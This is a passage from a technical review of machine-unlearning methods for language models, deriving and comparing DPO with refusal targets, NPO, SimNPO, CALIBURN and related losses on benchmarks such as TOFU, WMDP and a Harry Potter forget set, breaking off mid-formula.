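P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = σ(R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋))

where R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The reinforcement learning step looks for the model p that maximises

average of R(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

so a larger β makes it more costly to move away from the reference model. The solution is

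p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The first term is β times the log-ratio. The second is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With r₊ and r₋ for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, the probability of the observed preference is σ(β(r₊ − r₋)). The loss is minus its logarithm:

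L_DPO = − average over pairs of log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

For unlearning, y₊ is the refusal and y₋ is the refused text. The developer labels the refusal as preferred without anyone having compared the two. The argument from human preferences therefore gives little support for using the method here, and its justification has to come from how the loss behaves.

### The weight depends only on the margin

The gradient of the loss is

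∇L_DPO = −β × average of w × [ ∇log p(y₊ | x) − ∇log p(y₋ | x) ]

w = σ(−β(r₊ − r₋))

Each step raises the replacement's log-probability and lowers the refused answer's, with the same weight w. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin r₊ − r₋ grows, whereas gradient ascent keeps a weight of 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

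The weight is also the source of a problem, because very different models can have the same margin. The table uses β = 0.1.

| r₊ (replacement) | r₋ (refused answer) | Margin | Weight w | Replacement, relative to the start | Refused answer, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.119 | 22,000 times as likely | 1 in 22,000 |
| +20 | 0 | 20 | 0.119 | 485 million times as likely | unchanged |
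| −10 | −30 | 20 | 0.119 | 1 in 22,000 | about 10⁻¹³ |

A developer would hope for log-ratios of roughly +10 for the refusal and −10 for the refused answer. Log-ratios of +20 and 0 give the same weight, but the refused answer is as likely as it was before training. A log-ratio of +20 means that the refusal has become 485 million times as likely, which is possible because a whole sentence that the model had no reason to produce can start with a tiny probability. If the reference model gave the refusal a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, for example, the trained model now gives it a probability of about 0.1. The training signal is already below a quarter of its original strength, even though the refused answer has not become less likely.

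Raising the refusal's probability can increase the margin only up to a point. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this refusal's log-ratio cannot exceed about 22. Any further growth in the margin must come from lowering the refused answer's log-ratio, which has no lower limit.

### When both answers become less likely

With log-ratios of −10 and −30, the model has become less likely to give either answer, yet the loss is as low as in the good case. Both probabilities often fall in ordinary preference training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to take them to zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihood of both answers also fell on test data, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs.

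Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. They produced it by training three models with DPO on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at the lowest point, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless, since the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

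Their explanation is that the two answers share parameters. If the model represents them similarly, pushing one down drags the other down with it. For longer answers they measure the similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

where H₊ is the sum of the model's internal vectors along the preferred answer and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score also helps to explain why "Yes" gained. The update favours tokens that align with the difference between the two answers' output vectors, and subtracting "Never" from "No" can remove most of the negation that they have in common.

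The same paper reports that DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts reduced its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In most of the training pairs both answers were refusals, and the theory predicts this kind of failure when the two answers are similar. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores largely prevented the drop. The result is weaker evidence about unlearning than it seems, because the answers in an unlearning pair, such as "I don't know" and a sentence about Carmen Montenegro's novels, have much less in common.

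In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) identify another cause besides similarity. The loss reaches its minimum when the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of a standard preference dataset. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both answers fell, but the rejected answer's fell faster.

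Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the rejected answer can contribute. It replaces the trained model's probability for that answer with a mixture of the trained and reference models. In terms of log-ratios, the margin becomes

r₊ − log(κ × exp(r₋) + 1 − κ)

where κ is the trained model's share of the mixture, 0.5 in the main tests. However far r₋ falls, suppression can then add at most 0.69 to the margin. For log-ratios of −10 and −30 the weight is 0.72 instead of 0.119, so the loss pulls hard on the replacement answer to bring it back.

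On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with the small model and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model. These gains are modest and come from single runs on general preference data. Cho and colleagues also examined a common alternative, which adds an ordinary prediction loss on the preferred answer. With β = 0.1 and equal weights, the added term pushes on that answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the model drifts far from the reference model.

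Bounded-DPO looks less suitable for refused content than for general preferences. It is proved to keep the preferred answer at or above a fraction 1 − κ of its original probability, but only for a single pair and a steadily falling loss. For a refusal that started at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the guaranteed minimum is only 10⁻¹⁰. The mixture also weakens the downward push on the refused text very early. It multiplies that push by 0.5 at the start and by 0.05 once r₋ reaches −3, when the tokens of the 20-token example would still have an average probability of 0.69. The method relies on the replacement's probability rising until little is left for other answers.

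### "I don't know" and plausible alternatives on TOFU

The first tests of DPO with a refusal as the replacement answer on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, went badly. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the benchmark's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with standard settings. Training the model to forget 1 per cent of the authors lowered its utility score only from 0.62 to 0.58. At 5 per cent the score fell to 0.02 and at 10 per cent to zero, and adding a retain term raised it to 0.03 at best.

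At 10 per cent, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 0.7 for both the forgotten authors and the authors it should have kept. A model that refused every question would score about the same. One plausible reason for the low scores on both groups is that the replacement answer is "I don't know" whatever the question, so the model can lower the loss without learning which authors to forget.

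In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a fixed refusal differs so much from what the model would normally write that training has to change the weights drastically. Their method, AltPO, keeps the DPO loss but replaces the refusal with a plausible false answer to the same question. The model itself writes these answers when instructed to change the facts in the original. For a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the false answer might be romance. AltPO uses five alternatives per question, each paired with the true answer, and adds the ordinary prediction loss on the remaining authors.

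Mekala and colleagues tuned the settings for every method, including DPO with "I don't know". The results below are for forgetting 10 per cent of the authors. The last column shows the share of answers about forgotten authors that a language model rated as sensible and consistent with the question, whether or not they were true.

| Training on the forgotten authors | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers |
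|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Prediction loss on the alternatives only | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Prediction loss on the alternatives, gradient ascent on the true answer | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With tuning, DPO with a refusal kept a utility of 0.59 on the same model and task where Ji and colleagues measured zero. The collapse therefore came largely from the settings and the choice of when to stop. Ji and colleagues reported the epoch with the best forgetting, while Mekala and colleagues chose settings that balanced forgetting against utility. The method's sensitivity to these choices still makes it awkward to use. Even with tuning and a replacement answer, about a third of the model's answers about the forgotten authors were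 nonsensical or contradicted the question, sometimes by altering a name.

Supervised training on alternative answers alone produced a fluent model that forgot almost nothing. A model can learn a new answer without losing the old one, and forget quality detects this because it compares the probabilities of true and false statements instead of evaluating the model's reply. Plain supervised refusal training has the same weakness. Its loss has no term for the refused text, so that text becomes less likely only to the extent that the refusal displaces it.

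Forget quality also depended on the number of alternatives. It was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Training on a single alternative teaches the model to give one false answer with confidence, whereas a model never trained on an author spreads probability over many answers. Alternatives generated by a base Llama 2 model that had not been trained on the invented authors worked about as well (0.71). This is useful because a model trained on the facts may include some of them in its "false" answers.

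AltPO scores higher than the refusal version partly because TOFU compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data. The retrained model invents answers about authors missing from its training data, and AltPO trains the unlearned model to do the same. A developer who wants refusals would consider these answers misinformation, and a confident invention about a real person could do more harm than the truth. Mekala and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest filtering out low-confidence answers. They leave open whether an unlearned model should refuse or guess.

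According to the theory of Razin and colleagues, AltPO should be more prone to displacement than training with a refusal, because its two answers may differ by only a word or two. But the fluency scores show no sign of serious problems. Using several alternative answers may help, because probability that leaves one of them can move to another.

### Separate terms for refusing and forgetting

If one margin cannot control two probabilities, each can be given its own term. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) argues for this in models that should refuse harmful requests. Its first criticism of DPO is that the gradient raising the refusal's probability shrinks too soon. Once the refusal's log-probability has gained C relative to the harmful answer's, the weight on the gradient is at most about exp(−βC), even if the refusal is still unlikely.

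Their second complaint is that DPO does nothing to hold down replies outside the training pair. Raising one answer's log-probability normally pushes every other logit down a little, because the probabilities must add up to 1, and lowering an answer's log-probability does the reverse. DPO's gradient gives equal weight to raising the refusal and lowering the harmful answer, so their effects on other replies cancel (exactly, for one-token answers). An update may even make one of those other replies more likely by accident.

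Their method, called DOOR, adds two losses:

L_DOOR = average of [ −log p(y₊ | x, first k tokens of y₋) − (2/β) log σ(−βr₋) ]

The first term is supervised refusal training, with the addition that the model is given the opening of a harmful answer and trained to switch to a refusal. The second is negative preference optimisation, which needs no preferred answer. The gradient of the refusal's log-likelihood now always has weight 1, and the gradient of the refused answer's log-likelihood has weight 2σ(βr₋), which depends only on that answer.

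This separates the two cases that DPO weights equally. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +10 for the refusal and −10 for the refused answer, the weight on the refused answer is 0.54. With +20 and 0, it is still at its starting value of 1, because nothing has been removed. The weight on the refusal is constant, but its updates still shrink as the model learns it, because the prediction loss pushes up each refusal token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

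The first term is not tied to the reference model, so other data has to prevent the model from refusing everything. In the experiments, ordinary training on harmless instructions made up 80 per cent of the total loss. A variant gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "However". It identifies them by how much more likely they are under a safety-trained model than under the reference model.

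Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They report that these models resisted several kinds of attack better than models trained with DPO, including attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply. The evidence concerns whether a model refuses, so it does not establish that the underlying knowledge is gone.

A later study complicates the view that the rejected answer is mainly a nuisance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split DPO's loss into the half that raises preferred answers and the half that lowers rejected ones, and asked which half leads the model to its final behaviour. They collected the finished model's replies to held-out prompts and went back to checkpoints from earlier in training. At each checkpoint they computed

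δ = ∇L_end · ∇L_half

where L_end is the prediction loss on those final replies and L_half is one half of the DPO loss. A positive δ means that a step on that half moves the model towards the replies it will eventually give.

On prompts like those in the training data, the preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final replies. On prompts from a related but different dataset, the preferred answers moved the model towards its final replies early in training, while the rejected answers moved it away. Later in training, these roles reversed. To test whether a negative δ simply meant interference, Wang and colleagues removed each kind of answer during the phase when it moved the model away from its final replies. The model's replies got worse in both cases, which suggests that the opposing answers act as a useful restraint.

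Wang and colleagues then built a version of DPO that shifts weight from the preferred to the rejected answers during training, and its replies beat standard DPO's in judged comparisons. DOOR does roughly the reverse. It keeps the weight on the refusal constant and reduces the weight on the refused answer. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues trained for general helpfulness, where both answers in a pair are usually reasonable attempts and rejecting the worse one can teach something that carries over to new prompts. In refusal training, the preferred answer is nearly the same every time, and the developer needs the model to give it reliably.

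### Refusing after a partial answer

The most recent refusal-based method drops the preference loss altogether. JensUn++, from Peleg and colleagues, trains the model's next-token predictions to match a target distribution. On the forget set the target puts all the probability on the next word of a refusal, and on the retain set it is the original model's own distribution. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

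JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

The loss can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69) per token, so neither part of the objective can grow without limit, as the loss in gradient ascent can. The first token of each answer gets half the total weight, on the reasoning that a reply with a wrong start rarely ends up right.

To find a natural refusal, Peleg and colleagues asked each model questions that nobody could answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day in 1863. For Llama, this produced "I am unable to verify this information", and they added "Unfortunately," to the front because it improved forgetting. The predecessor, JensUn, used "No idea" as its target, but its models could depart from that answer after the first word. One model began its reply with "No" and went on to repeat "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani".

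The most important ingredient, which Zhao and colleagues also used, is training on some refusals that come after the start of the true answer. Half of the forget examples go straight from the question to the refusal. In the rest, the first i tokens of the true answer come before the refusal, with probability proportional to 1/i, so shorter openings are more common. When the question is how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, the training text may be "73 Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information". The target at the position of "73" is also "Unfortunately", so the model learns both to refuse at once and to switch to a refusal if it has begun to answer.

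When the refusal was trained only directly after the question, without these partial answers, the model still revealed 48 per cent of the facts under at least one phrasing, compared with none when they were included. The training loss in this weaker version had fallen below 10⁻⁶, so the model had met its training objective almost perfectly. This version is the closest available test of plain supervised refusal training, although its loss is not the usual prediction loss. The result is consistent with the earlier example of the 20-token answer, in which only the first token became unlikely and the rest stayed easy to elicit.

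For the main test, Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a benchmark of facts that the models had learned in pretraining. It has 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and the legal guardianship of Britney Spears. The researchers test each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the topic) and indirectly through clues. A fact counts as forgotten only if no phrasing reveals it. The models unlearned the topics one after another.

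| Model and method | Facts still known (%) | Gibberish replies (%) | Retained knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B, before | 88 | 0.2 | 53.1 |
| JensUn | 4 | 73.2 | 47.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 50.1 |

A language model classified replies as gibberish or not, and its labels differed from those of human readers on only 4 of 278 replies. On Ministral, the two methods removed nearly the same number of facts, so the main gain was in fluency. The new method also barely changed general ability: Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 58.0 to 57.8 per cent.

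These are the best results for a refusal target in any of the studies described here, but they do not show that the new loss is better than DPO's, because DPO was not among the ten methods compared. The results are also partly due to the training data. SUITE pairs each forget question with a retain question of similar form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and this pairing improved the other methods too. A developer could add both the pairing and the partial answers to DPO.

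The remaining damage is concentrated in facts the models should have kept about the same subject as the refused content. On these facts, such as the year of Challenger's first flight, Llama's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 38.7 per cent and Ministral's from 38.7 to 29.3 per cent.

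## Negative preference optimisation without a replacement answer

The main difficulty in using DPO for unlearning is choosing the replacement answer. Training on a fixed refusal can make the model refuse questions it should still answer, and a plausible false answer can amount to misinformation. In April 2024 Zhang and colleagues avoided the choice with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats each refused text as the rejected half of a preference pair and omits the preferred half. A developer needs only the forget set and a frozen copy of the original model.

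"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" presents NPO mainly as a repair for gradient ascent. It argues that reversing training probably makes some movement away from the original model unavoidable. It attributes collapse to the speed of that movement and proposes a loss that slows it down.

### Deriving the loss from DPO

For a single pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)). Dropping the preferred answer's log-ratio r₊ leaves −log σ(−βr), where r is now the log-ratio of the refused text. This equals log(1 + exp(βr)), and Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 2/β:

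L_NPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) log(1 + exp(βr))

The loss approaches zero as r falls and can never go below it, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower limit. Since the reference model is frozen, the gradient of r is just the gradient of log p, and the chain rule gives

∇L_NPO = average over the forget set of 2σ(βr) × ∇log p(y | x)

This is the gradient ascent update with a weight of 2σ(βr) on each text. The factor 2/β in the loss makes the weight 1 at the start of training, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. The table uses the 20-token answer again, with β = 0.1 and the fall in probability spread evenly over the tokens.

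| Log-ratio r | NPO loss | Weight 2σ(βr) | Push on each target logit, gradient ascent | Push on each target logit, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −10 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| −50 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.93 | 0.013 |

The push under NPO rises slightly at first because each token's gradient grows faster than the weight shrinks. By r = −50, the NPO push has almost vanished, while the push under gradient ascent is close to its maximum. As in DOOR, the weight depends only on the refused text, so making a refusal more likely does not reduce the weight.

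### Gradient ascent as the limit of small β

For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the logarithm of 1 + exp(βr) is close to log 2 + βr/2. Multiplying by 2/β gives

(2/β) log(1 + exp(βr)) ≈ (2/β) log 2 + r

The first term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, and r differs from log p only by the reference model's fixed log-probability. As β approaches zero, NPO's gradient therefore converges to that of gradient ascent, and the weight stays at 1 however far the text's probability has fallen.

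A large β causes the opposite problem. With β = 1, the weight on the 20-token answer is already below 0.0001 at r = −10, when each token still has a nearly even chance of appearing. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *CALIBURN* how narrow the useful range can be. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with NPO to forget Harry Potter, using 132 short questions and answers, and varied β while keeping the learning rate and number of epochs fixed.

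| β | Score on Harry Potter questions | Score on knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 82.4 |
| 0.05 | 10.6 | 46.2 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 |
| 0.2 | 41.4 | 55.2 |
| 1 | 42.6 | 73.5 |

At β = 0.2 the model lost a third of the knowledge it should have kept but forgot nothing about Harry Potter. The forget set here is very small, so the numbers may not carry over to larger tasks. But they show that a weight that fades early is not enough to confine the damage to the forget set.

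### Why the drift is slower

Zhang and colleagues proved the difference in speed for binary logistic regression, a classifier that gives the label 1 a probability of σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where x is the input and θ the parameters. Their theorem assumes that

- there are no more forget examples (n) than parameters, and no forget input is a linear combination of the others;
- the starting parameters have bounded length, and the lengths of the inputs are bounded both above and away from zero;
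- the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, with every inner product between two of them at most C₀/n in size.

Training is plain gradient descent with step size η, which is at most 1 for the NPO result. The distance from the starting model is the size of the change in the scores ⟨x, θ⟩ on the forget examples. After t steps this distance lies between two bounds:

Gradient ascent: C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n

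NPO: C₁√n × log(C₂ηt/n + 1) and C₁√n × log(C₃ηt/n + 1)

The constants differ between the two results but don't depend on t. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

Under the near-orthogonality assumption, each example's score moves almost independently of the rest. Each step of gradient ascent then lowers the refused label's score by roughly the same amount. Under NPO, the drop per step shrinks exponentially as the score falls, because the weight is close to 2exp(βr) once r is well below zero. Each further drop of the same size therefore takes more steps than the last, by a constant factor.

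Suppose gradient ascent lowers the log-ratio by 10 every 100 steps. With β = 0.1, NPO takes about 136 steps to go from 0 to −10, about 284 to go from −10 to −20, and about 4,700 to go from −40 to −50. Because NPO slows down this much, training for somewhat too long does little extra harm.

The theorem is about speed and does not establish whether NPO does less damage for a given amount of forgetting. With a single forget example and no retain term, NPO and gradient ascent push the parameters in the same direction, so with very small steps they follow the same path at different speeds. Any better trade-off must come from having several examples, because NPO gives little weight to those already forgotten, or from a retain term, which has more influence as the forgetting gradient shrinks. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language-model experiments, including those in the same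 paper, use AdamW, which rescales updates and so partly cancels any slowdown that affects all examples equally.

### The first tests, on synthetic data and TOFU

The synthetic experiment used a classifier with 128 trainable parameters, small enough to retrain, so Zhang and colleagues could directly measure the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models. They drew 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples from Gaussian distributions in 16 dimensions. Labels were more likely to be 1 in the forget set and 0 in the retain set.

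When the forget and retain inputs had different centres, every method except ordinary training on random labels, the counterpart of "I don't know", came within 0.005 of the retrained model on the forget set by step 1,200. After that, gradient ascent's distance from the retrained model on the retain set grew without levelling off, even with a retain term. With NPO or DPO plus a retain term, that distance rose slowly and then levelled off. NPO with a retain term gave the best trade-off between the distances on the two sets, and plain NPO did better than plain gradient ascent. The gradient ascent runs needed a learning rate ten times smaller to stay stable for 2,000 steps.

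For TOFU, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for ten epochs and counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful. On the smallest task, forgetting 2 authors, some older methods passed. Gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply. On the 10-author task, only the NPO variants passed, and on the 20-author task, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's utility. These results use each method's best epoch, which favours gradient ascent.

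When asked about forgotten authors, models trained with NPO and a retain term wrote fluent sentences in the style of the original answers but with the facts wrong, roughly as a retrained model does. Models trained using DPO with a refusal often answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions. On the forget set, the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a larger divergence is not a sign of better forgetting, and that maximising it is the wrong goal.

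Further experiments used larger forget sets than the benchmark's standard tasks. NPO with a retain term was again the only method to pass when the model had to forget 20 or 30 per cent of the authors in the dataset. At 50 per cent, its forget quality was only about 0.001, still far better than the alternatives. Raising the weight of the retain term to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05 with a utility over 0.55, and a weight of 12 did the same at 90 per cent. No earlier method had met this standard even at 10 per cent. In all these larger tasks, forget quality was measured on the 20 authors from the standard task, as a proxy for the whole forget set.

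The retain term helped with forgetting as well as utility. On the 20-author task, forget quality rose as the term's weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell as the weight increased to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. The main results therefore come from combining NPO with the retain term, and the bounded loss alone doesn't explain them.

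### SimNPO and the case against the reference model

Later in 2024, three of the four researchers who devised NPO joined Fan and colleagues in arguing that it uses the wrong measure. NPO measures how far a text's probability has fallen from its original value under the reference model. Some texts need a larger drop than others, and the reference model doesn't indicate how large the drop should be.

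If two refused answers of 20 tokens each start with average per-token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, these fall to 0.29 and 0.11 by the time both answers reach r = −20. NPO then gives both answers the same weight, 0.24, although the first is still about as likely as the second was before training began.

Fan and colleagues split TOFU's 10-author forget set in half, included only one half in the model's training data, and then used NPO to unlearn both. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorised, so nearly all the useful effort had gone into data that didn't need unlearning.

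The effect of length is less clear. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long text gets a larger total push and its probability falls faster at first, but its weight also fades sooner. Fan and colleagues emphasise the faster fall and conclude that NPO forgets long answers before short ones, but their approximation supports this only while β times the length is small. With β = 0.1, halving every token's probability gives a 20-token answer r = −14 and a weight of 0.40, and a 100-token answer r = −69 and a weight of 0.002. Still, on TOFU they found worse forgetting on the shorter half of the answers (0.58, against 0.81 on the longer half). Whichever lengths are favoured, the strength of the push depends on length, which is a poor measure of how well the model knows something.

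Another objection to NPO concerns the early phase of training. Each example's gradient weight starts at 1, whatever the text, so NPO begins as gradient ascent and can do most of its damage before the weights differ much. On TOFU, model utility dropped sharply in the first epochs.

Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is

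L_SimNPO = average over the forget set of −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log p(y | x) − γ)

The constant γ demands a larger drop in probability. Raising it cost utility, and the best balance came with γ = 0. In that case the weight on the gradient of log p is

(1/|y|) × 2qᵝ / (1 + qᵝ), where q = p(y | x)^(1/|y|)

and q is the geometric average of the token probabilities. For the 20-token answer with β = 2.5, a value in the range that Fan and colleagues searched, the second factor falls from 0.73 at the start to 0.28 and then to 0.002. As β approaches zero, it becomes 1 for every text and the method reduces to gradient ascent divided by length. That stripped-down version already forgot much better on TOFU than ordinary gradient ascent with a retain term, which suggests that a good part of SimNPO's advantage comes from the division by length.

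On the split forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves and kept a utility of 0.57, against 0.49 for NPO. The differences were smaller on the standard tasks. With 10 authors to forget, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58. With 20, it raised forget quality from 0.29 to 0.45 and utility from 0.55 to 0.62. On MUSE's news articles, SimNPO scored 44.8 on questions about the forget set, compared with 56.9 for NPO and 33.3 for the retrained model. Both methods scored about 38 to 40 on knowledge of the retain set, below the retrained model's 53.8. On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO scored twice as high as NPO on retained knowledge (48.3 against 23.7), but it scored zero on the forgotten books, where a retrained model scores 28.9.

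Fan and colleagues isolated the same biases in a toy experiment. They trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences drawn from ten symbols. The retain sequences moved mostly among three of the symbols, and each of two forget groups moved among three others. When one forget group had short sequences, or when the model had never trained on it, NPO treated the two groups unevenly, while SimNPO treated them more evenly.

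### What the reference model contributed

The reference model provides a useful measure of how predictable each text was before unlearning. SimNPO's weight depends instead on absolute probability, so an ordinary sentence that any competent model would predict well, like the Harry Potter line about making telephone calls, keeps a heavy weight until it has become improbable. NPO would also lower the sentence's probability, but its weight would shrink after the same proportional fall in probability as for any other text of that length. Neither loss solves the missing-targets problem for such a sentence.

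It is unclear how much this matters in practice. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO moved away from the original model at about the same logarithmic pace as NPO, far more slowly than gradient ascent. They concede that the method has no theoretical guarantee yet. However, when Yang and colleagues ran SimNPO on WMDP's cybersecurity material without a retain term, its performance collapsed between the first and second epochs. After one epoch, the model scored 34.2 per cent on the hazardous questions and 54.3 per cent on the MMLU exam. After two, the scores were 25.5 and 28.8 per cent, both near guessing. NPO still scored 55.3 per cent on MMLU after three epochs, though it had forgotten less of the hazardous material. On biology, the second epoch of SimNPO was the one that worked, cutting the hazardous score from 54.1 to 27.1 per cent while lowering the MMLU score by nine points.

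### Weights from the model's own confidence

Yang and colleagues share the objection to a fixed reference and add that it grows less informative as the model moves away from it. Their method, CALIBURN, puts the model's current doubt in its place. For each token with probability p, the loss is

−log [ 1 − σ(β log( p / (1 − p̂) )) ]

where p̂ is the same probability treated as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it. The update is again gradient ascent with a weight, this time one weight per token:

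β × pᵝ / (pᵝ + (1 − p)ᵝ)

With β = 1, the weight is p, and the method is the same as weighted gradient ascent at α = 1. With larger β, the weight rises more steeply from near 0 to near 1 around p = 0.5. The table compares the weights when all 20 tokens of the running example have the same probability. It omits SimNPO's factor of 1/|y| and CALIBURN's leading β because only the pattern down each column matters.

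| Probability per token | NPO, β = 0.1 | SimNPO, β = 2.5 | CALIBURN, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The methods differ more when the tokens in an answer have unequal probabilities. If only the first token of a twenty-token answer has become unlikely, NPO and SimNPO reduce the weight on the whole answer. CALIBURN keeps nearly full weight on the other nineteen tokens, which the model still predicts with confidence.

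An ablation supports the token-level weights more strongly than it supports removing the reference model. It used the small Harry Potter question set, for which the untrained model scored 40.0 on a larger set of test questions. CALIBURN lowered that score to 0.7. A version that kept the token-level weights but used the frozen reference model lowered it to 21.2, and a version with one weight per answer lowered it only to 35.0. MMLU stayed between 59 and 60.3 per cent in all three.

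The main comparison used no retain data. Each cell in the next table gives the score on the refused topic, then the MMLU score. The model was Zephyr-7B for the first two topics and the 3-billion-parameter Llama, trained on the books, for Harry Potter.

| Method | Biology, MMLU | Cybersecurity, MMLU | Harry Potter, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.7, 58.1 | 44.0, 58.1 | 40.0, 60.5 |
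| Gradient ascent | 24.7, 25.3 | 33.8, 48.8 | 0.0, 24.9 |
| NPO | 62.7, 56.9 | 36.9, 55.3 | 25.2, 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 27.1, 47.4 | 34.2, 54.3 | 6.9, 51.8 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4, 51.4 | 28.7, 53.0 | 2.3, 52.2 |

NPO removed almost none of the biology knowledge. The confidence-based weights removed more than NPO on every topic and did less harm than gradient ascent, but they still lowered general knowledge scores by between five and eight points. In the Harry Potter task, adding a KL retain term to CALIBURN prevented most of that loss, with MMLU at 59.5 per cent and a score of zero on the books.

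Other results are less favourable to CALIBURN. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SatImp, a rival token-weighting method, removed nearly as much Harry Potter content, and the model scored 70.1 per cent on MMLU, against 66.6 with CALIBURN. On TOFU, with a smaller Phi model and a retain term, CALIBURN passed the 0.05 threshold only on the smallest task. With 10 authors to forget, it failed and utility fell from 0.52 to 0.42, while weighted gradient ascent passed with almost no loss of utility.

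Confidence is also an imperfect sign that a token carries refused content, because models predict grammar at least as confidently as facts. Yang and colleagues sorted some tokens by hand and checked how their probabilities changed. In one Harry Potter passage, CALIBURN cut the probability of "Snape" by 90 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent under NPO, but barely changed the probabilities of "in" and "let". The formula gives all of these tokens almost the same weight, so something else must protect the common words, perhaps the many other contexts that support them. This protection was incomplete, as the probability of "us" fell by 16 per cent and that of "a" by half.

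### A margin that tells training when to stop

All of these losses leave the developer to decide how long to train, usually by saving many versions of the model and testing each one afterwards. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, built the decision into the objective. Their method, MASC, compares the logit z_t of each refused token with those of the k tokens the model considers the likeliest alternatives:

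m = βz_t − log [ sum over the k alternatives v of exp(βz_v) ]

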